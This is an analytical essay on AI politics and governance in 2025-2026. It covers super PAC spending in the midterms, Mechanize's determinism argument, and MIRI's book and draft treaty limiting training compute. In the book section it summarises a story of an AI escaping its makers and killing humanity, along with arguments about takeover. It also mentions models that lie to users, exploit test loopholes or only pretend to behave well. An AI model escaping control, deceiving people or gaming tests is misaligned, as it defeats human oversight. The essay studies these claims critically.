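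In June 2026, after a dispute over the safety of Anthropic's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the company, and it took down its Fable and Mythos models. Accelerationists had warned of this kind of government action for three years. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says that the controls effectively created a licensing regime, which could later cover other laboratories. Biden's order had only required companies to report. Sacks had already stepped back from daily work, and Krishnan was about to leave. 404 Media's headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, which uses the movement's insult for people who want AI slowed, overstates the change in this period, because White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch was still pushing to override state laws that month. Officials still wanted fast development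 in general, but one model frightened them, and they acted before they had a policy for it. Three months later Trump signed a voluntary accord with the AI companies.

### Leading the Future and its opponents

While the White House focused on the states, the industry prepared for the congressional elections of November 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a $100 million network, in August 2025. It consists of a nonprofit, which can run advertisements without naming its donors, and super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One super PAC supports Democrats and another supports Republicans. The network wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules.

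Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, though its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million raised directly, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife were also among the largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, says that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog considers this a breach of the disclosure rules.

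Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up a rival network, Public First, which supports stricter safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, formed in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. The contest was therefore partly between the leaders and backers of two AI companies, and neither large network was asking for a pause.

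The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most capable models. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

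Leading the Future had beaten Bores, its main target, and legislators considering a similar law could see what had happened to him. But Bores's side spent nearly twice as much and still lost, so money can't have been decisive by itself. The winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had reason to say so after losing, but it may be true.

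### The midterm results

After the primaries, both networks mostly withdrew. Sledge calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest late bet was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Its largest sums in competitive races, taken from Stan, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, turned out as follows:

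| Candidate supported | Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (Republican) | South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million, including a closely linked super PAC | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (Republican) | Montana, House | $590,428 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | North Carolina, House | More than $500,000 | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Florida, House | More than $300,000, in the primaries | Won |

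Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". Across the whole campaign, AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 seats. Before the vote, Sam Altman of OpenAI had said AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman had backed out of a further $25 million donation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Leading the Future could still point to dozens of winners because it had spent most of its general election money on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how spending small amounts on many certain winners inflates a group's success rate, using the example of the crypto industry's Fairshake, whose record is easier to analyse. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive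 races, or 56%.

It is harder to say whether anybody lost a seat because of AI. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Republicans were therefore losing with or without AI money. Most of the Republicans backed by Public First also lost, though they should have done better if voters had been choosing between the two networks' policies. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in important races. Democrats in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin did win after campaigning on that anger, but many Democrats who campaigned on other issues also won.

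In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their decision. The question combined the two subjects, and voters were not asked which way these had influenced their vote. People also tend to agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and HR NEWS noted shortly before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. The local ballot measures are better evidence because they were specifically about data centres, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41. However, opponents are most likely to force a vote where a project is already unpopular. A person who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may also be content for the company to build it in the next county, which would not slow AI.

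The election therefore gives fairly good evidence that spending can't protect the industry from an angry public, and that a candidate gains little by siding with the industry. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the slogan "beat China" had not resonated "at all in places that it really needed to". Her remark is about how the race argument sounds to voters and has no bearing on whether China would stop. The result also didn't test support for a halt, since hardly anyone was offering one. The winners had not settled on a plan either. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, and by the end of November some of his committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction.

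### Mechanize and the three meanings of "inevitable"

Leading the Future's donors plainly believed that Congress could slow AI down, since they would not otherwise have given money. Barnett and two colleagues at Mechanize had argued in October 2025 that in the long run it could not. Their essay, *The future of AI is already written*, is the plainest statement of technological determinism in the debate. They claim that whatever humanity chooses, it will end up with much the same technologies, in much the same order and by similar means. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that publishes forecasts and data on AI. When Besiroglu announced Mechanize, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called him a traitor, Fortune reported.

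"Inevitable" can refer to the order in which technologies arrive, when they arrive, or the form they take. Much of the essay's persuasive power comes from moving between these meanings, even though evidence about one may have very little bearing on another.

Some of the order of inventions is certainly fixed. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody can invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses, or electric lighting before learning to generate electricity. But those two requirements still allow six of the 24 possible orders for the four inventions, and the telescope comes before the electric light in only three of the six. Drago makes the same point about weapons: nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. This leaves room for Buterin's d/acc. Drago adds that Mechanize is itself trying to change the order, by hurrying to build machines that replace workers before anyone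 has built good ones that help them.

When people independently invent the same thing at about the same time, that is evidence about when the invention became possible. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany built jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Applying this to AI, they estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed in about 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

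These cases show that an invention seldom depends on one inventor. They don't show that it would have arrived on time if a law had stopped all the inventors, because nobody tried to forbid the telephone or the jet engine. Suppose five teams are working on a problem, and each has a steady chance of solving it that works out to one success every five years on average. The first solution comes after about a year. If one team gives up, the average wait grows only to fifteen months, which is why a single company achieves so little by pausing. If a treaty stops four of the teams, the wait grows to five years, and if it stops all five, nobody solves the problem while the treaty lasts. These cases are therefore a good argument against Anthropic pausing alone, but a poor one against the agreement that PauseAI wants.

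A list of simultaneous inventions leaves out anything that nobody invented. Drago's example is Roman concrete, which was lost for almost two thousand years. He says that if the Romans had never made it, nobody would know it was missing. He also thinks that people chose to speed up AI, and that their choices brought general AI decades closer. Google published the design behind today's language models when it might have profited more by keeping it secret, and wealthy donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. His estimate of decades is a guess, but Nvidia would have sold fewer chips without those choices.

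Barnett and colleagues examine whether people can refuse a technology by looking at cases where the technology had no good substitute. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press well enough to stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. All of these technologies spread because a person could copy them cheaply and in private. A trained AI model can be copied the same way because it fits on a few disks, but training one takes a data centre full of chips that very few companies can make. This history suggests that governments would find it very hard to recall a dangerous model after its release, and much easier to stop a company from training it.

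Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and Barnett and colleagues rely on them because many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. But President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Restraint kept the number low, though not at zero. That would not reassure anyone who thinks one misaligned superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, so MIRI has more reason than most to take this example seriously. Human cloning is harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain, because countries have held back from it. They answer that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. That is reasonable, but as Drago observes, it narrows their claim from technology in general to technology that brings a quick and overwhelming advantage.

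In the essay's conclusion, Barnett and colleagues expect machines that replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a company can send a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They find a parallel in evolution, which produced nearly the same eye in octopuses and vertebrates. Drago replies that spiders do well enough with eight eyes. Refrigerators are a more relevant example. Anybody in 1900 could have predicted that people would want to keep food cold, but not what kind of machine they would use. Refrigerators could have run on gas, but according to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, they run on electricity because the power companies influenced what people bought.

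Drago thinks people afraid of losing their jobs will create a large market for AI that keeps them useful, but that the opportunity may close because people who have already lost their wages can't buy such tools. Robots do have a cost advantage, and his market may never grow large enough to overcome it. But whether an AI system replaces workers is only one aspect of its form. Another is whether it does what its makers intend, and the history of telephones or octopus eyes has no bearing on that. A company could automate every job with systems that obey people or with systems that don't, and the arguments for full automation apply equally to both.

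## 2024 to mid-2026: MIRI's book and its draft treaty

MIRI's leaders think governments could stop AI, unlike Mechanize's founders, who think nobody can stop it for long. MIRI's leaders don't expect governments to do so, but since 2023 they have put most of their effort into persuading them. They published a book for the public in September 2025 and a draft treaty two months later.

### Why MIRI put politics above research

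Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, set out its new priorities at the start of 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI would work for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain its views to a wide audience, and continue its research, probably as the lowest priority. Its staff had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers expected artificial general intelligence within ten years. But politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s site for a week. At a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their p(doom).

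Bourgon wrote that policy efforts like the new plan seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. That is a reasonable way to choose between plans, but his evidence was mostly that people were listening, and a senator can ask for a probability without agreeing to act on it. He therefore had a smaller request for governments that would not halt AI now. They could at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

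Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI's long-run strength was research, and that officials and company leaders lacked solid technical arguments more than philosophical ones. She also doubted that campaigners would win much regulation within one to three years, and she was right about the US Congress. A reader worried that if MIRI staked its name on alignment being hard and companies then made progress, or seemed to, people would stop believing its other warnings. Someone replying for MIRI accepted the risk, saying he would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought researchers could solve alignment in time.

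MIRI explained its tone in a May 2024 communications strategy. Several people had told its communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay close to accepted opinion and save credibility for when it mattered. She gave three reasons for refusing. Many other groups already took the moderate approach, and some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. Audiences can tell when someone is managing them. Legislators usually compromise so that every side gets something, which in this case would produce laws too weak to keep anyone alive. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they believed that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

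The third reason is the most doubtful. A legislator who believed this would presumably support a halt, but one who gave it a 10% chance might support only an off switch. A campaigner who asks only for a halt may lose the second legislator's support. MIRI partly allowed for this by also asking for an off switch. It left protests to PauseAI and other groups, and planned a short book for general readers, with a longer online reference for the details.

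### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky wrote the book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers much of the same ground as Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, in plainer language and with many parables. The middle third is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers and ends up destroying humanity. Without the stories, the argument runs roughly as follows:

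1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may succeed.
2. Developers grow AI systems, they don't design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can read the system's goals in those numbers or write in different ones.
3. Goals that arise in this way match what the trainers wanted only loosely, and the mismatch appears when the system gains new options. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and people went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet and provides almost none.
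4. A superintelligence with goals of this kind would want the resources people live on, and would have a reason to stop them from building a rival to it.
5. It would win any conflict with them.
6. People could not learn from the failure, because nobody would be left to try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die.

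The first premise explains why they are alarmed, but the conclusion is conditional, so it doesn't depend on that premise. They use the "if" to answer the charge of fatalism. They treat the result of building superintelligence with present methods as fixed, but they think people can still choose whether and when to build it. In the last chapter they remind readers that many people after 1945 expected a nuclear war, and that it didn't happen partly because people worked to prevent it. The word "anyone" covers careful developers as well as careless ones, so they also reject the race argument.

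This position is consistent, and it is not fatalistic. But it depends heavily on the forecast that leaders who understood the danger would act. The heads of the leading AI companies are a discouraging example, because they signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and kept building AI. MIRI answers that they are stuck in a race none of them can end alone, which is true, but governments are in the same position.

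The title is justified only if the other five premises are all very likely to be true. If each were 95% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold would be about 77%. If each were 80% likely, it would be about 33%. Yudkowsky has long warned against this kind of calculation, because people who break a prediction into many steps tend to give each step too low a probability. A one in three chance of extinction is much lower than the title claims, but most people would still find it far too high, so a reader can think the book badly overconfident and still want the halt.

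### Mechanize's objection

Mechanize answered the book in late 2025 with an essay called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The company objects partly to the book's method, saying that the book's title leads readers to expect evidence but they find analogies and fiction. In the chapter meant to show that training produces alien goals, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a conversation between two aliens watching the Earth and vignettes about an invented company, with hardly any research on real systems. Mechanize argues that because their claim is about the methods companies use today, they should be able to test it on the models those methods have produced.

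Mechanize asks for a prediction that could fail, though it does not insist on seeing a hostile superintelligence before it believes in one. It argues that MIRI's supporters can treat lying or cheating by a model as confirmation, and can explain away good behavior by saying that the model is too weak to do harm or is only pretending. A theory that fits both results gains no support from either. Mechanize also objects to the comparison with evolution, which left people with a taste for ice cream. It says developers have far more control than natural selection did, because they choose the training data, watch what the model does and correct it. Because Mechanize expects AI to bring enormous benefits, above all in medicine, it thinks anyone who wants to withhold them needs much better evidence than MIRI has offered.

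A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy had made a similar case in 2024. He put the chance of doom below 20%, believed several people at MIRI put it above 80%, and said that anyone so confident should be able to predict something surprising about AI before the end comes. Yudkowsky had replied to this sort of complaint that endpoints are easier to predict than the paths to them. Another commenter defended him, saying that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. A third pointed out that the same scientists also forecast the climate of 2040, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next week. A fourth replied that people saw birds fly and guessed that humans would one day fly too, long before anyone could have described a working aircraft.

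The third commenter has the stronger argument. Birds showed that flight was possible, just as human brains show that intelligence is, but MIRI claims to know what a superintelligence would *do*. Yudkowsky's record also counts against him. One commenter recalled that he expected a small group to write a self-improving program and dismissed neural networks, and that old MIRI parables about wish-granting machines led no one to expect chatbots that mostly understand what people mean.

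MIRI's researchers cite as evidence that developers have tried hard to stop their models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in tests, and giving forbidden answers to cleverly worded requests, but have not fully succeeded. Someone who thought training was merely imperfect would also expect these failures. If they were 90% likely under MIRI's theory and 70% likely under this milder theory, a reader who initially gave MIRI's theory a 20% chance should raise that to only about 24%.

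Mechanize's objection is therefore a good reason not to be 95% sure of disaster, but it doesn't justify being 95% sure of safety. If we can learn little from weak systems about how a superintelligence would treat people, then the good behaviour of today's chatbots is weak evidence too. Mechanize's belief that AI will lengthen lives is also a forecast. An untestable danger can still be real, and anyone who says there is too little evidence for a halt should be able to name the evidence that would be enough and explain how people could get it in time.

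### What other critics said

Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thought its argument depended on AI improving very suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares used to argue for this at length, but in the book they largely assume it. If systems improve gradually, developers can learn from milder failures first. Max Harms of MIRI replied that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump. However slowly AI improves, some system must be the first that could take over, and the methods that worked on weaker systems have to work on that one. Harms is right, but Christiano had accepted this point in 2022 and still expected developers to learn a good deal from weaker systems.

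The philosopher William MacAskill added that a flaw in an AI's goals need not be fatal. An AI that disliked risk might prefer a guaranteed modest share of resources to a gamble on taking everything. MIRI would reply that developers can't reliably train in that preference either. The dispute therefore depends on how accurately training shapes goals, which nobody has settled by experiment.

### Four futures

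In May 2025, MIRI policy researchers Peter Barnett (not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize) and Aaron Scher published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They described four ways governments might deal with advanced AI and judged each by whether it would prevent loss of control, misuse, war and permanent tyranny.

| Future | What happens | Main danger, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI, then stop it together | The agreement may break down or concentrate power |
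| US national project | The American government races to superintelligence and tries to control it alone | Loss of control, or war with a rival that fears defeat |
| Light touch | Companies carry on with little regulation | Loss of control, and misuse as powerful models spread |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states hold each other back by threatening to attack AI projects | Miscalculation, and secret projects nobody can sabotage |

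The second future is close to Aschenbrenner's plan, the third to American policy in 2025, and the fourth to the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Barnett and Scher preferred the first, a halt. The four futures overlap more than the table shows, because a halt also needs a way to deal with countries that cheat, and the draft treaty allows sabotage as a last resort. Under the draft, though, written rules define a violation and inspectors gather the evidence, whereas in the fourth future each government decides for itself when it is threatened.

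### The training cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 18 November 2025. The draft treaty has fifteen articles, most with notes on their reasons and precedents. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, call its numbers best guesses. The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first two members of an Executive Council. Beneath the Council, a technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, but either country could veto the body's decisions.

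The central rule limits the number of operations developers may use to train a system:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, except for approved uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

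The cap is a tenth of the threshold that PauseAI proposed and that European law uses for its strictest duties, and a hundredth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the cap, including V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, since many are free to download and nobody could recall them. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team say the cap is this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They would rather limit what a system can do than how much computing goes into it, but no one can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

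### The chip register and a worked example

People could evade limits on training by training in secret, so governments would register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would find its clusters and place them in declared sites. Private owners could keep their chips and continue running permitted systems, and large data centres could stay where they are.

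Scher and colleagues chose 16 so that a cluster too small to register would need a long time to reach the cap. If C is the cap, n the number of chips, r the operations each can perform per second, and u the share of that speed a developer gets in practice, the time is

t = C / (n × r × u)

An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in its faster, less precise arithmetic, and a developer who uses it well gets about half of that. So

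t = 10^24 / (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

or two years. In the slower, more precise arithmetic it would take four. The same chips reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, in about a week.

Larger clusters reach the cap much sooner, which matters if a government hides one. The second column of the table below gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily authorities could find a cluster. The times are calculated from the formula, and the last column uses Biden's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap.

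| H100s | How easy to find | Time to reach the cap | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Too small to register | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Probably hard | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A government that hid 1,000 chips could break the cap within a fortnight, but it would need years to train something on the scale of a leading model. So with present methods, the register would work reasonably well even if inspectors missed some fairly large clusters. But the last row shows that a declared data centre could break the cap in an afternoon, so somebody has to know what the chips are being used for as well as where they are.

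Inspectors would therefore watch the declared sites continuously, using cameras, power measurements, and reruns of the work operators reported. They could also connect the chips with slow cables. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow models to run. Chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify would have to stay off. Scher and colleagues also discuss Buterin's idea of controlling chips remotely, but they think secure hardware would take another two to five years to develop.

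New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that such factories need. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the nuclear treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

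### Limits on research

The most intrusive part of the draft would have governments ban or control research on making general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, on training them across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing such research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

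Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they aren't excited about it. They include it because researchers have been finding better methods so quickly that the computing needed to train a system of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, it would have fallen by a factor of 81. The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which now needs 3.2 years to train a system that takes 10^26 FLOP, could by then train an equally capable one in two weeks. The 16 unregistered chips could do it in about two and a half years. Governments could lower the limits to keep up, but within a few years they would be registering gaming computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

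The trend may also be faster than they assumed. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog lists a December 2025 analysis suggesting that the cost of matching existing abilities might be falling 60-fold a year. At that rate, the 81-fold drop would take about thirteen months. If the research ban slowed progress to a tripling every four years, the same drop would take sixteen years. The value of the cap and the register therefore depends mostly on how well the research ban works.

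Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some training in the subject. A ban would stop large companies from working openly on better methods, which is where much of the progress comes from. Scher and colleagues admit that it would do much less against a few people with an unusual idea and ordinary computers.

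American courts might also object. The draft cites a 1946 law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the best-known case in 1979. Officials would also have to judge which mathematics brings superintelligence closer, as they would under PauseAI's limits on publication.

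### Inspections and their weak point

A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. People who reported violations could claim asylum abroad. The United States and China would also keep spying on each other, which the draft permits and partly relies on.

But a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A refusal would give the other side some information, but it would not show whether the building contained an AI project or an unrelated military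 secret, and an inspection is most needed when that is unclear.

### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China also stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The draft therefore gives other countries reasons to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members would need special permission to buy the chips or the equipment to make them.

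If a country still went ahead, members would turn to sanctions and travel bans, and then, as a last resort, to what the draft calls Protective Actions: sabotaging computers, seizing chips, or destroying a data centre by military force. The state that acts would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Members would also promise not to retaliate against one another for such actions. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

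The draft adds rules to Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal. They address some of the objections to it, but not the most serious one, that a country which never signed may retaliate. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training an AI system is one. The council would review each action afterwards, but the United States could veto any finding against itself.

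A member could leave after a year's notice if it first gave up or disabled its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain subject to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, as an example of how hard this is to prevent.

### How the halt would end

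The treaty has no end date, and its articles contain no test for lifting the restrictions. In the accompanying discussion, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting them: a field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years, wide agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single project under worldwide supervision to build the superintelligence. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. All of this could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't think anyone can know in advance that it would be enough.

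These conditions are more informative than PauseAI's, but they are still hard to apply. Researchers would have to earn their record on weak systems, and MIRI itself argues that success with weak systems is little evidence of success with strong ones, so by that standard no record would ever be long enough. Bourgon raised a version of this problem in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, writing that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to go on. He mentioned an alternative from Soares, that people should first make themselves more intelligent, or copy human brains into computers, and leave alignment to the resulting minds. Officials would then not have to certify a superintelligence, but the end of the halt would depend on technologies that may be further away than AI.

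The fear that a halt would never end is reasonable in this case, because the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the rules, and either could prolong the halt for reasons of its own. MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent. Bourgon says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, and the halt is meant to let people build it later without dying.

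### What resembles nuclear arms control

Most of the draft treaty's mechanisms have precedents. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor more than 700 nuclear sites, with over 1,400 cameras. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors spent years stationed outside each other's missile factories. In 1974 the two countries capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a numerical limit much like the draft's limit on AI training. In 1922 the naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships, some of them new. These cases show that rivals sometimes accept limits they can't enforce by themselves. The two superpowers distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now.

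AI chips are also like enriched uranium in that they are expensive, few factories can make them, and large numbers of them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The comparison fails in other ways. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays the same. A data centre can switch from answering questions to training in three hours, but a reactor can't switch from making electricity to making a weapon that quickly. A trained model can also be copied, unlike a warhead.

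Past arms control treaties also had an easier task, because they could tolerate some failures. The 1991 START treaty let each side keep 6,000 warheads, so a few dozen hidden ones would not have changed much. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has not stopped four countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the world has survived. MIRI thinks a single failure would be enough to kill everyone, so its treaty would have to work better than any before it. To someone who puts the danger at 10%, a treaty that delayed superintelligence by fifteen years and then collapsed would still be well worth having if researchers used the time.

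The draft will also become outdated. It deals mainly with training, but companies have learned to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer before they answer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for MIRI's fellowship programme, examines this trend and what it may mean for the treaty's thresholds. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that once a model can do a large part of AI research, governments will have to supervise how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of that much research, but this judgement becomes less reliable with each new generation of models.

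Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to sign the draft soon. They admit that it would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI, cost companies a great deal and create powers that a government might abuse. They think the alternative is more likely to end in tyranny, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might be controlled by ten people or fewer. They also sketch a gradual route in which the United States and China would first issue joint declarations and exchange information, then test inspection methods, and only later accept limits. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a version in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote in the abstract that the political will did not exist.

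Most campaigners would not print such a low estimate of q, the chance that a campaign succeeds, in their own proposal. The estimate also counters the suggestion that MIRI is in denial about politics. It remains uncertain whether leaders who came to fear superintelligence would choose this treaty. They might equally decide to build superintelligence first and put the military in charge, which is the second of Barnett and Scher's futures and the one closest to the history of the atomic bomb.

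### The Statement on Superintelligence and the dispute over sides

A month before the draft treaty, the Future of Life Institute published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who advised Obama and Biden.

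People could agree on the statement because it leaves out nearly everything in the draft treaty, including air strikes, the research ban and the cap of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as a description of what such a prohibition could look like, but it differs from the statement on public support. The statement makes that support a condition for lifting the prohibition, while the treaty leaves the decision to the American and Chinese governments and has no article requiring them to consult anyone.

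In the same month Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* made the statement a test of whether people belonged to the camp that would race to superintelligence or the one that would not. The draft treaty helps show what is wrong with this division. A researcher at Anthropic might welcome the treaty if both governments signed it, but give that a 2% chance and work on alignment in case they don't. Tegmark would put her in the racing camp because of her employer, although she agrees with MIRI on the policy itself and disagrees with it about q.

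Tegmark could reply that q depends partly on whether people like her speak up. MIRI's communications manager made a similar appeal in 2024, asking people who had privately worried about AI for years to start talking about it. But a researcher gives up little by signing a statement and can go on with her work, so this argument supports signing but only weakly supports resigning.

The sceptic under Tegmark's post had complained that nobody had explained how diplomats would get such a treaty. The draft, which appeared four weeks later, covers only part of that question. It describes in detail what governments would have to do and gives a possible order for doing it, but doesn't explain what would make two rivals start.

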